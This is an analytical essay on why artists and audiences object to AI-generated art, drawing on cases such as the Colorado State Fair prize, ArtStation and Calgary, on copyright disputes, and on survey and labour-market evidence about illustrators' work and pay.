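# The backlash against AI-generated art: lost skill, lost meaning and lost work

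## What people object to in AI-generated art, and how to tell the reasons apart

AI-generated art is visual art or music that a computer model produces from a written request. Developers train these image and music generators on large numbers of existing works, nearly all made by people. Image generators reached the general public in 2022, and song generators followed by 2024. Both met strong hostility from artists and part of the audience. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners, has banned AI music, and many conventions keep AI images out of the halls where artists sell their prints.

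Critics object to AI-generated art for different reasons. Some fear for artists' livelihoods, some resent the use of artists' work without permission, and some think a machine cannot make art at all. The main reason matters because a licence fee might satisfy the second group but would not satisfy the third.

### How generators learn, and what their output costs

To train an image model, developers first download copies of works and pair each one with a text description. The law firm HHR Art Law (2025), summarising a US Copyright Office report, says that developers often make several copies of a work while assembling a dataset, then temporarily reproduce it again to show it to the model in batches. In diffusion, a common method for images, a program adds random noise to a picture and the model estimates the original, using the description as a guide. The program then adjusts the model's internal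 numbers so that its next estimate is slightly closer. After a very large number of rounds, the model can produce a new picture from pure noise and a new description.

Music is similar. *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling* (2026) started with 54,894 openly licensed tracks, which were cut into 30-second clips, stripped of vocals and captioned by other models. Keeping one clip per track left 457 hours of music. MusicGen-small, an older and better-known generator, was trained on about 20,000 hours of private data. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists 54,000 hours for SketchSong and 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous sound, for SongBloom. At that scale, a developer who wanted permission for every track would have to ask a great many people.

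Once a model is trained, each further work costs almost nothing to make. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Song and Zhao, 2026) describes a free music generator that makes a full song in under ten seconds on a home graphics card. Users can adapt it to a musical style with a few songs. The paper presents this as a way for musicians to capture their own style, though nothing in the technique limits them to their own songs. For pictures, OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens, the units in which it bills an image, so a picture that takes 5,000 tokens costs 15 cents.

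### Five objections

According to the job threat explanation, people object because AI takes artists' work or lowers their pay. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals, three quarters of whom live mainly from art. Eighty per cent felt that they compete with generative AI, 90% believed it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 54% believed it had reduced their income. Ninety-nine per cent disliked it, but that figure probably overstates dislike across the profession. The researchers recruited at a convention and through their own online networks, and they presented the survey as being about effects on the workplace, which they concede may have drawn in people with strong negative views. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) found far more division among about 250 artists: 60.6% saw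 AI models as a threat to art workers, and 46% called them a positive development in art. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a few artists held both views.

On the status-threat account, people object because a skill that took years to learn no longer brings admiration, whether or not it ever earned money. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge, who runs a studio that uses these tools, and O'Hare (2026) describe the same change optimistically. They call the ability to draw, light, mix or render the "How" of creative work, and they think it is becoming a utility, like tap water, while taste and intent become scarce. Someone whose standing rests on the "How" may well see this as a demotion. Among the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed, one comic artist was demoralised mainly because part of the public did not seem to care how bad the generated images looked. That complaint is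 about appreciation, and an artist whose income had not changed could also make it.

The consent objection is that developers trained their models on artists' work without permission, credit or pay. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) treats these as three separate demands, and they can conflict. Some artists want their names attached to what a model makes from their work, while others fear that the credit would tie them to low-quality output. The demand for permission has wide support among those who speak up. Woodbridge and O'Hare recount a British government consultation on copyright in which 88% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who answered through the online portal wanted developers to license works in every case. Three per cent backed the government's preferred opt-out system, in which developers may train on a work unless its owner objects. People who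 answer a copyright consultation are not a representative sample of the public.

Some people object to the art itself because they think machine-made work lacks something art needs, such as effort, intention or a person with something to say. A Chinese painter told Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, that real art carries traces of the artist's struggle and that AI images erase them. Novice artists in *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) said that generating a picture is too easy and that the result contains none of the maker's own thought. For some people, the objection depends on how much of the image AI makes. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, quote a marketing worker who would use AI to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster, because that would take away "the integrity of art itself".

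The last two objections are to poor quality and deception. "Slop" is a dismissive word for careless, mass-produced AI content, and a person can hate it without holding any theory of art. Deception is a separate grievance, and it also hurts artists who never use AI. One respondent to Jiang and colleagues now records most of the process of making a picture as proof against false accusations of using AI. Better models would improve quality but make deception worse, since good fakes are harder to spot.

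### Two senses of devaluation

Artists often say that AI "devalues" their skill. This can mean that they are paid less for it, or that people respect it less.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that the effect of automation on pay depends on whether it takes over a job's expert tasks or its simple ones. In American data covering four decades, software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, and their wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost their expert tasks, tracking and pricing, to scanners and software. More people could then do the remaining work, and wages fell 13% while employment grew 175%. If the expert part of illustration is drawing, generators have taken it over and pay should drop, but if it is understanding what a client needs, the illustrators who remain could end up better paid.

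Respect does not have to follow price. People still admire a hand-sewn shoe, though few cobblers can live by making them.

Two invented artists show how losing respect differs from losing income. Nora has painted portraits in the evenings for fifteen years and has never sold one. Friends used to ask how she did it, and now they ask which program she used, so she has lost respect but no income. Marek lives by commissions. He used to paint forty book covers a year at $500 each, and now he paints twenty-five at $400, which cuts his income from $20,000 to $10,000. His clients admire his work as much as they ever did and tell him so, but they now have a cheaper way to get a cover.

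Marek and Nora might both say that AI is devaluing art, but a grant of $10,000 a year would make up for Marek's loss and not Nora's. Compulsory labels on AI images might restore some of Nora's standing, because friends would know that hers are painted, but they would do little for Marek, whose clients already know what they are buying.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when one condition changes and the rest stay fixed.

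| Explanation | Hostility among people with no income at stake | If artists receive pay for lost work | If developers license the training data | If quality improves | In other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job threat | Weak, mostly sympathy | Falls | Falls only if the fees replace lost income | Rises, as a better substitute takes more work | As strong wherever AI threatens as many jobs |
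| Status threat | Strong among skilled amateurs | Little change | Little change | Rises | Strong where skill is slow to learn and a source of pride |
| Consent objection | Present, strongest among people whose work developers used | Little change | Falls sharply | No change | Strong where models learn from workers' own output, as with writers; weak for cashiers |
| Objection to the art itself | Strong, audiences included | No change | No change | No change | Weak, except where people think the work needs a human being |
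| Poor quality or deception | Strong among anyone who has to look or listen | No change | No change | Quality complaint falls; deception complaint may rise | Wherever output is bad or its origin hidden |

Early evidence on the first column comes from Meng and colleagues, who followed 17 Chinese digital painters for five years. By 2025 the professionals rated the use of AI in creative work at about 8 out of 10 and the hobbyists at about 6, and the hobbyists worried more about falling demand for art. If the threat to jobs were the only reason for objecting, the professionals should have given the lower ratings and worried more. But the comparison rests on five professionals and three hobbyists, so a single person could shift it, and the professionals may have warmed to the tools because they had learned to profit from them. Across the whole group, the average rating rose from 1.2 in 2022 to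 8.1 in 2024. Over the same two years, their agreement that copyright and authorship need clarifying also rose, from 8.4 to 9.6. An AI enthusiast could easily agree with that statement, so it is a weak measure of the consent objection, but it does suggest that a person can come to accept the tools and still object to how copyright and authorship are handled.

Many artists seem to care more about the terms on which their work is used than about payment. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, the two most common answers to a question about fair compensation were to ask for no payment provided nobody used the model for profit (22%) and to donate the work freely (20%). One participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse AI, said that asking for consent would make the technology feel "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that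 people would use the resulting models for images that demean others.

The last two columns need a comparison across occupations. If people objected only to lost jobs, their hostility should rise with an occupation's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or assist with. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, considering both current AI and an imagined AI that outperforms people at lower cost. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that a majority would automate 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined one. But respondents found automation morally repugnant in about 12% of occupations, including those of artists, funeral directors and athletes, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article reposted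 by SUFE, a Shanghai university.

In a Pew survey covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), 73% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs for cashiers, compared with 59% for journalists. Yet Friis and Riley list cashiers among the occupations where the public would accept more automation than AI can currently provide. Bystanders seem able to expect heavy job losses without moral outrage, so their protectiveness towards artists must come from something other than the number of jobs lost.

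Friis and Riley did not ask people about automating their own jobs, so their findings may not apply to workers facing automation. Employees outside the arts commonly resist AI too. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly a third of workers in one survey admitted to sabotaging their company's AI efforts, by refusing to use the tools or by turning in deliberately poor work. Of those, 30% gave fear for their jobs as the main reason. The threat to jobs may explain much of the anger among artists but little of it among their audience.

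### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The reasons critics give may not show what bothers them most, because some reasons are more respectable than others. Anyone can recognise the wrong in "they took my work without asking", while "I will earn less" sounds self-interested and "people no longer admire what I can do" sounds vain. An illustrator who feels all three has good reason to lead with the first, especially when considering a lawsuit, since courts hear claims about copying but not about hurt pride.

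People may react to AI art first and find their reasons afterwards, without any dishonesty. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a single tendency to moralise best explained attitudes to four different uses of AI, including art, and interprets this as intuition guiding later reasoning. Most opponents also remained opposed when asked to suppose that AI proved beneficial. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity and take it as a sign of moral conviction. The single tendency is consistent with the intuition-first interpretation but does not prove it, because a person with one considered principle, such as that machines should not stand in for people, would also give matching answers about all four uses.

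Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe public anger at AI as partly a moral panic, in which people blame a vague target for wider economic grievances. Their argument depends on "AI" being a vague word that covers chatbots, data centres and imaginary killer robots. It applies less well to art, where the target is often a particular picture or company's training data.

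Whether artists use AI is no clearer a guide to their views on it than what they say. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) cites research in which market pressure led artists to adopt AI that they personally opposed.

More than one of these objections can apply at once. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects angry replies to a man who announced that he had made a children's book with AI tools, and the replies mix several complaints. One called the book "a slap in the face" to people who do their own work and pay their illustrators, which is an objection about both respect and money. One objection can also strengthen another. In *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, quotes the Office's view that a generator trained on recordings "aims to occupy the same space in the market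 for music". On that view, musicians' own songs help to build their competitor, so the objections about consent and lost work describe the same injury. A selfish motive doesn't make an objection wrong, either. An artist who mostly fears for her income may still be right that developers should have asked for permission.

The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where one grievance is missing, because they show whether the hostility persists without it. The dispute over an AI image that won a prize in Colorado, for example, involved little money. Experimenters can go further by showing people the same picture twice, labelled once as a person's work and once as a machine's. Any change in the rating then comes from the label, not from the picture's quality or the artist's lost fee.

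## AI images that won prizes and places: Colorado, ArtStation and Calgary

On August 29, 2022, Jason Allen won first place and $300 in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made largely with the image generator Midjourney. It was one of the first AI-generated images to win such a contest.

Allen competed in the "emerging artist" division, which the fair reserved for art students and for amateurs whose sales did not significantly affect their income. Eleven people entered 18 images in his category, including three from Allen. The fair defined digital art as practice that uses digital technology to create or present a work, a definition broad enough to cover an AI image generator.

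Allen said he entered prompts, the written requests that a generator turns into pictures, at least 624 times. He chose one image, retouched it in Photoshop, enlarged it with an AI program called Gigapixel and printed it on canvas. He told the fair that he had used Midjourney. The two judges later said they had not known Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway.

There was little argument at the fair itself, but artists on social media accused Allen of cheating. He answered that he had broken no rules, and under the rules as written he was right. But someone who rides a bicycle in a footrace has cheated even if the organisers forgot to ban bicycles, because everyone else understood the race as a test of running. Allen's critics seem to have understood an art contest as a test of making pictures, while the judges were content to compare the finished pictures. Since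 2023, the fair has required entrants to disclose any use of AI.

The prize money was small, and the division's rules excluded anyone who depended on selling art, so the prize threatened nobody's living. An illustrator in another state could still have read the result as proof that clients would soon accept AI-generated pictures too. The ten people Allen beat had the most direct grievance, yet most of the anger came from strangers who had lost nothing in Colorado. They were probably reacting to what the win implied for artists elsewhere, which could mean lower pay, less respect or both.

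### Allen's claim to be the author

Allen applied to register copyright in the picture three weeks after winning. He named himself as sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner learned about Midjourney from the press coverage and asked for his prompts. Allen refused to disclose them and described them only in general terms, such as the type of scene, tone, use of colour and period style.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the Office would have registered Allen's own contributions if he had disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated. He declined, and the Office refused registration for the last time in September 2023. He sued a year later.

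The lawyers argue that a prompt conveys an idea, while copyright protects only the form an author gives that idea. They compare Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector may have worked hard, but the painter is still the author. On their account, the 624 attempts show how little control Allen had. Nothing in the record suggests that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, so each time he could only take the whole image or try again. The lawyers add that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users revise an existing image in plain English.

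Allen's main reply is a comparison with photography. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that he accuses the Office of a double standard, because photographers receive copyright even when the result is unexpected or shaped by chance. Both sides had finished their written arguments by spring 2026. In July, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described Allen as asking the court to overturn the refusal. In March, the Supreme Court had declined to hear a related case from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, but he had named a machine as the only author. A ruling on Allen's picture would probably be the first to address how much human direction is enough for copyright.

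Allen could have registered copyright in his own edits, but he chose to fight for authorship of the whole picture. Money may explain part of that choice, since rights in the retouching alone would do little to stop others from selling copies. But the fight has been expensive. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a timeline of the case, records that in April 2025 his lawyer asked to withdraw because Allen had not been able to pay all of his legal bills. Recognition seems to matter to Allen as well as to his critics. When he cites his 624 prompts, he accepts their premise that an artist earns credit through work, a premise American copyright law rejects.

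### The ArtStation protest

Professional standing and income are harder to separate on ArtStation, a portfolio site where game and film studios look for artists. In December 2022, its users filled the front page with copies of an image showing the letters "AI" under a red prohibition sign. They objected to AI pictures appearing beside their own work and to developers using their portfolios as training data.

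ArtStation took down many of the protest images. It also introduced a "NoAI" tag, which artists could use to tell developers not to train on a project, but it continued to allow AI images on the site. The tag addressed only the complaint about training, and it was a weak remedy because it was only a request and did not prevent anyone from copying a picture. It did not help artists who resented sharing the front page with generated images.

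The dispute was still going on almost four years later. In September 2026, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reported a new policy and noted that some artists thought there was an easier solution. The length of the dispute suggests that the tag did not satisfy users. They might have accepted an effective way to withhold their work, but ArtStation had never offered them one.

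A place on ArtStation's front page brings artists admiration and can lead to a job offer. If recruiters can no longer tell painted pictures from generated ones, skilled artists lose both.

### The Calgary residency

In early 2026, Calgary's public library advertised a temporary paid post for an artist who used AI "ethically as a collaborative partner in their creative process". *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (Heer, 2026) describes the response. Nearly 3,000 people signed a petition to halt the programme until the library had consulted local artists and its funders. One local artist called the plan "very disheartening, very demoralizing", and the mayor, whose city provides more than 80% of the library's funding, called it a "terrible idea". When the library held a public discussion, panellists and questioners repeatedly raised AI companies' use of people's work without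 consent.

The post went to Paul Freeman, who had been making art for about thirty years. In the 1990s he made collages on a photocopier, divided each one into a grid and repeatedly enlarged the pieces until he had a wall-sized work. He liked the odd marks the copier added. At the library he used a similar method with an image generator, splitting a small image into four and slowly expanding each part, and he kept the strange details the model introduced. He had never used a command line before, and AI systems wrote the software for him. Heer, who watched him work on a vast scene of insects, thought it clearly came from the same mind as his earlier art.

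The opposition began when the library advertised the post, before the public knew who would get it, so the petitioners cannot have been reacting to bad pictures or a lazy artist. Lost work explains only part of the response, because the library was filling one ten-week post and far more people signed the petition than could have hoped to get it. Many signers may have objected to a public institution honouring a technology they considered unethical. Heer finds that objection understandable, though he admired what he saw of Freeman's work. The residency remained controversial after the library chose Freeman, despite his long record.

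### Skill as a signal

In an essay in Art Style's *AI and Future Creativity Politics* (2026), the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon uses signalling theory, which biologists and economists developed separately, to explain why artists would resent an AI user who takes no work from them. A demanding act can reveal a hidden quality if people or animals without that quality would find the act too demanding to copy. A male bowerbird, for example, builds an elaborate structure that he never lives in, which shows females that he has energy to spare. In Licon's view, a skilled painting similarly shows that its maker has persistence, coordination and intelligence. Someone using a generator can produce the same visible result without any of these qualities.

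An invented example shows how this harms painters who don't use AI. Suppose anyone would spend up to 10 units of effort to be admired for a fine portrait. A trained painter can make one with 6 units, while an untrained person would need 30, mostly for practice. Only trained painters will make them, so viewers can safely assume that a fine portrait is a painter's work. Now a generator reduces the effort to 1 unit for everybody. If 10 painters in a town keep painting and 30 neighbours each generate an equally good portrait, a viewer who sees one of the 40 has only a one in four chance of seeing a painter's work, so the painters get less credit for the same work as before.

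Licon supports his view by pointing out that people pay many times the price of a cinema ticket for a back-row seat at a live show, even though film gives a director far more control than theatre does. They do so partly because the actors cannot hide their mistakes. He also offers an explanation that does not depend on signalling. He thinks a work's history is part of what the work is, so a perfect copy of the Mona Lisa is a different and lesser thing because Leonardo did not paint it. This second explanation is a version of the objection to the art itself.

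The two explanations imply different remedies. A video of the painter at work would restore the signal, but no video could give a generated picture a human history. Experiments can test whether people treat effort as a cue to value. The weakest part of Licon's case is his evolutionary claim. He reasons that art must have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, because it takes time and energy and every known society has it, but a demanding habit can also persist as a by-product of something useful. His argument about AI holds without this claim, since it depends only on viewers inferring ability from pictures and caring about what they infer.

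### The test of cameras and painting software

Digital painting software lets an artist undo a stroke, move a figure or change a colour in seconds. But a person who can't draw a hand on paper can't draw one on a tablet either, so the software saves everyone effort without closing the gap between trained and untrained people, and the pictures still signal skill. Signalling theory therefore predicts that digital painting would meet some early suspicion and then be accepted. Consistent with that prediction, many of the artists who protested against AI images on ArtStation work digitally themselves.

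Photography is a harder test, because a camera let people with no training produce an accurate likeness. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued in 1884 that photographs were made by a machine and had no human author. The Supreme Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and it treated these choices as his own invention.

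Photographers earned respect for such choices as viewers learned which were difficult. Licon expects something similar with AI, as people find new, hard-to-fake ways to show ability. But a nineteenth-century photograph did not look like an oil painting, so a painting still showed that its maker could paint. An AI generator can imitate both paintings and photographs, so a separate contest category for AI images would help painters prove their skill only if entrants told the truth about how they worked.

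Viewers also have trouble seeing the effort in a generated picture. Someone might get an equally striking image on the first attempt, and Allen kept his prompts secret, so viewers can't tell from the picture that he made 624 attempts. A single good photograph can also be luck, but a photographer can show a hundred good ones as evidence of skill. An AI artist could build the same kind of evidence, and Freeman's decades of related work come close to it.

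### Whom lay people credit for AI images

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, tested how ordinary people assign credit by holding an online exhibition of AI art with 432 American participants. One group of 95 made pictures with the image generator DALL-E 3 and rated their own. A second group of 169 also made and rated their own pictures, then each judged four from the first group. The remaining 168 only judged. The makers of the ten highest-rated pictures each won $25 and a place in an online gallery.

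On average, participants agreed slightly that making the images took creativity and effort, but neither agreed nor disagreed that it took skill. The signalling argument predicts roughly this result, since people can like a picture without believing that its maker is skilled. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that each party was an author, where zero is neutral and 3 is the strongest agreement. It also shows the share of participants who would give that party commercial rights over the image.

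| Possible author | Average agreement | Would give commercial rights |
|---|---|---|
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | About 50% |
| Person who wrote the prompt | 0.51 | Over 60% |
| The AI model | 0.03 | About 19% |
| Company that developed the model | −0.48 | About 33% |

Participants thus gave the artists behind the training data about as much credit as they gave the person who wrote the prompt. The instructions may have encouraged this by explaining that such models learn from human-made pictures. The prompt writers also did far less than Allen. They took about six minutes on average, half of them generated two images or fewer, and none could edit the result.

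Makers in the first group rated their own images 1.7 to 2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than other people did, and these scores decided the prizes. They did not favour themselves in the same way when asked who should hold hypothetical rights. Lima and colleagues conclude that real money brought out the bias. That is plausible, but every maker was competing for a prize, so the study can't separate greed from pride in one's own work.

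The researchers also expected competitors to mark down their rivals, but found no sign of it. Competitors scored other people's images about the same as neutral judges did, and credited the makers with more creativity and skill. They may have been generous because they had just used the generator and seen how much its results varied. They also gave other makers more credit as authors than they gave themselves, perhaps because an author also takes the blame if a picture turns out to copy someone.

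If rivalry alone made people hostile to AI images, these competitors should have shown some hostility. But they all used the same tool, so nobody faced an opponent who had skipped years of training. A contest between painters and people using generators would better test the Colorado dispute.

### Do critics protect a closed profession?

Defenders of AI art often see the backlash as gatekeeping. On this view, trained artists enjoy a privilege that depends on other people being unable to draw, and they call a tool immoral because it ends that privilege. Woodbridge and O'Hare write that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work with a surface quality close to that of a full studio in 2020. That teenager may have had no money for art school or free evenings to practise.

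The gatekeeping and signalling accounts share most of their facts. Skill can only serve as a signal if most people lack it, so whatever protects the signal also keeps people out. The accounts differ on whether this exclusion is fair. Drawing is more open than most professions because pencils are cheap and lessons are free online, but practice takes time, and some people have much more free time than others.

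The three disputes only modestly support the claim that the backlash is gatekeeping. The Colorado division was already open to amateurs, and Allen's critics had no power over who could enter. ArtStation's users came closer to gatekeeping, because they wanted the platform to restrict what appeared beside their work. In Calgary, the library, not the local artists who complained, controlled access to the post, and it chose an artist with a thirty-year career.

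The philosopher Ksenija Savčić questions whether AI generators democratise art. Her example is Botto, a project in which a community steers an AI system that makes pictures. According to the editorial in Art Style, she argues that people who say AI democratises art conflate the claim that the pictures count as artworks with the claim that people who engage with them are taking part in artistic practice. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, just as a piano recording lets millions of people hear music without teaching them to play.

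That is a good reply to the claim that everyone with a generator is now an artist, but it applies less well to someone like Freeman, who spent weeks shaping a single image with a method he had developed over decades. It also offers little to people who can't draw because of a disability and may have no other way to make pictures.

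## What has happened to illustrators' work and pay

Illustrators who draw for clients could lose paid work, because a publisher or advertising agency can now generate a picture that it would once have commissioned. Less was at stake in Colorado, where nobody's living depended on the prize, and in Calgary, where the residency was a single ten-week post. Musicians have similar worries about royalties and game developers about layoffs, but illustrators sell pictures, which are exactly what image generators make.

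The Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 British illustrators in 2026, and 46% said they had lost work because a client chose to use AI (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). The share was 32% a year earlier, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026, *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*). More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous twelve months, and 22% of that group had lost more than half of it.

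Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate its value, more than half put the year's loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. These sums probably overstate the typical loss, because illustrators who simply get fewer enquiries can't add up the missing fees the way those who lost a regular client can.

An illustrator usually learns that a client has switched to AI only if the client admits it or the generated picture appears in public. The survey will therefore have missed some losses and included others that had a different cause. The association warns against blaming AI for everything, because the economy has been weak and creative budgets have been shrinking for years. The watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie makes the same point in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, describing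 agencies losing contracts and publications closing.

The share of people who report losing work to AI could have risen from 32% to 46% even if clients were switching to it more slowly than before. Someone who lost a single commission to AI in 2024 can still truthfully report in 2026 that they have lost work to it.

### Who answers a survey about AI

The Association of Illustrators' survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opened by describing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of illustrators' work. It said that the results would support campaigning and talks with the government. It also asked for answers from people whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey. If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to respond as those who had not, the true share who had lost work would be about 30%, not the 46% found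 in the survey. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 22%.

The mix of respondents also affects the overall figure of 46%. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others, so about two in five respondents must have belonged to the first group. If the true proportion in the profession is one in five, the overall figure would drop slightly, to about 41%.

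Two thirds of Jiang and colleagues' respondents were LGBTQ+, and a quarter were disabled. The researchers suggest that freelance art may be easier to enter than salaried work for people who face discrimination from employers. These people may have fewer alternatives if commissions become scarce.

Other surveys of artists and related professions report losses. The trade site WritersServices describes a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and illustrators. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, and The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers one by the Freelance League of Japan. Illustratoren Organisation, the German illustrators' association, published its survey results in *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025).

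| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | Illustrators among 787 members | Lost work to AI | About 25% |
| Association of Illustrators | 549 British illustrators | Lost work to AI | 46% |
| Association of Photographers | About 600 British photographers | Lost work to AI | 58% |
| Illustratoren Organisation | 856 illustrators, nearly all members | Felt the effects of AI image generators | 63% |
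| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly North American | Disruption to their job or business | 61% |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same 378 artists | Lower income because of AI | 54% |
| Freelance League of Japan | Manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers | Lower income because of AI in the past year | About 12% |

Much of the variation between the surveys' results comes from their questions. A German illustrator whose client sends an AI-generated sketch has felt the effects of AI without losing any money. An illustrator can also lose a commission and still have a good year. The Japanese survey used a stricter test, counting only respondents who said that AI had lowered their income in the past year. But Jiang and colleagues also asked about income, and their figure is more than four times as high. Artists in North America may really be worse off, but their sample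 probably leans towards AI's strongest critics.

About 600 of the photographers' association's 3,000 members responded to the survey. Roughly 350 photographers, or 12% of the membership, would have lost work even if none of the members who didn't respond had lost any.

### What clients and employers now ask for

AI has also changed the commissions that illustrators still get. In the British survey, 62% had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, a collection of pictures showing what the client has in mind. Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated picture, 31% reported pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had faced demands for faster delivery.

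When a client hires an illustrator to redraw a generated picture, the client has already used the generator to settle the composition, and the illustrator does the finishing work. People usually hope for the opposite from automation, that machines will do the routine work and leave them the interesting part. An illustrator could receive a normal fee for this work and still feel demoted.

Illustrators were unhappy with their fees before image generators existed. One told Creative Boom that cover art paid around £450 fifteen years ago and that some publishers now offer £350. Generators have been widely available for only the last few years of that period, so they can't explain the whole decline. In July 2026, *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) reported that only 21% of 380 illustrators felt fairly paid.

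In Germany, more than half of the illustrators had raised their hourly rate or planned to. But 58% wanted to do more illustration, and the obstacle they named most often was a shortage of work. Among those who made their living mainly from self-employment, 23% had net sales of less than €12,000 in 2024.

In Jiang and colleagues' survey of artists, about a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said their bosses or clients discouraged it, and a third said neither. The encouragement came mostly from employers, particularly larger companies that expected to save time. One respondent's former boss had told staff that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although every department that tried it had reported mixed results. Another artist said the encouragement was so strong that using AI felt mandatory.

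Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged AI because they worried about copyright, quality or reputation. One illustrator said publishers enforced a ban while advertisers were more relaxed. Another said art directors would blacklist anyone caught using it. A few artists had gained from the backlash. A traditional printmaker reported that the spread of AI images had brought in more customers, who turned out to care about handmade work.

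Even so, 57% of respondents thought they had less power to negotiate than before, and 6% thought they had more. A third said clients or employers expected work sooner, while 65% had noticed no change in deadlines. Because clients can now threaten to use a generator, an artist's bargaining position can weaken even if no client uses one.

Many respondents also described feeling disrespected or demoralised, for reasons beyond their own loss of work. One illustrator was discouraged that younger artists were giving up art because they saw no future in it. Others resented online viewers who now inspect pictures for signs of AI instead of enjoying them.

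In the German survey, by contrast, satisfaction with appreciation at work was 87%, higher than in 2023, even though the share of illustrators who felt the effects of image generators had risen from 23% to 63% in the same two years. This fits the invented example of Marek, whose clients still admired his pictures but bought fewer of them. But appreciation at work is only one kind of respect, and these illustrators may still think that the wider public values their skill less. Illustrators whose clients treated them worst may also have left the profession before the survey.

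### American earnings to 2024

If AI were already lowering artists' pay across the board, national statistics should eventually reflect it. The economist Makridis looked for such an effect in the United States in a study for the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, which he describes in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. He used an index of exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks open to AI. Music directors and composers scored about 0.70, special effects artists and animators about 0.54, actors about 0.18, and dancers 0.04.

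The study compares how artistic occupations more and less exposed to AI fared before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A recession or a rise in ticket prices could affect all artists, so studying composers alone would prove little. But if composers and animators did worse than dancers and actors only after 2022, AI would be a plausible reason.

Artists in occupations more exposed to AI did not clearly do worse. In employers' wage records from 2017 to 2024, their earnings grew slightly faster, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Those records cover salaried staff, and many artists are freelancers, so Makridis also used the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey of individuals. In that survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but part of the gain had faded by 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly, starting in 2022,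 and stayed high through 2024. Employment growth was modestly weaker in some exposed occupations in 2023.

The finding of no clear fall is uncertain. Makridis told W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were high. The true change could therefore as easily be a small loss as a small gain. The data also stop in 2024, whereas the British illustrators described losses up to 2026, so pay could have held up through 2024 and fallen since.

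A more serious problem is that the index measures exposure to the wrong technology for illustrators. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* explains that the index estimates exposure to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can draft a contract or suggest ideas for a cover, but an image generator can produce the cover itself. An occupation that consists mainly of drawing might therefore get a low score even though AI threatens it directly.

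Misplacing an occupation in this way can hide a loss completely. Suppose image generators reduce the earnings of both animators and illustrators by 5%, and the index puts animators in the exposed group and illustrators in the comparison group. Earnings in both groups fall by the same percentage, so the comparison shows no effect. American statistics also combine illustrators with painters and sculptors in one occupation, so gallery sales could hide a fall in book-cover work.

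Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* treats ChatGPT's release as a shock that nobody anticipated, which makes it less likely that artists had changed jobs to prepare for it. The study is better evidence about language models and artists in general, where it counts against predictions of a sudden collapse.

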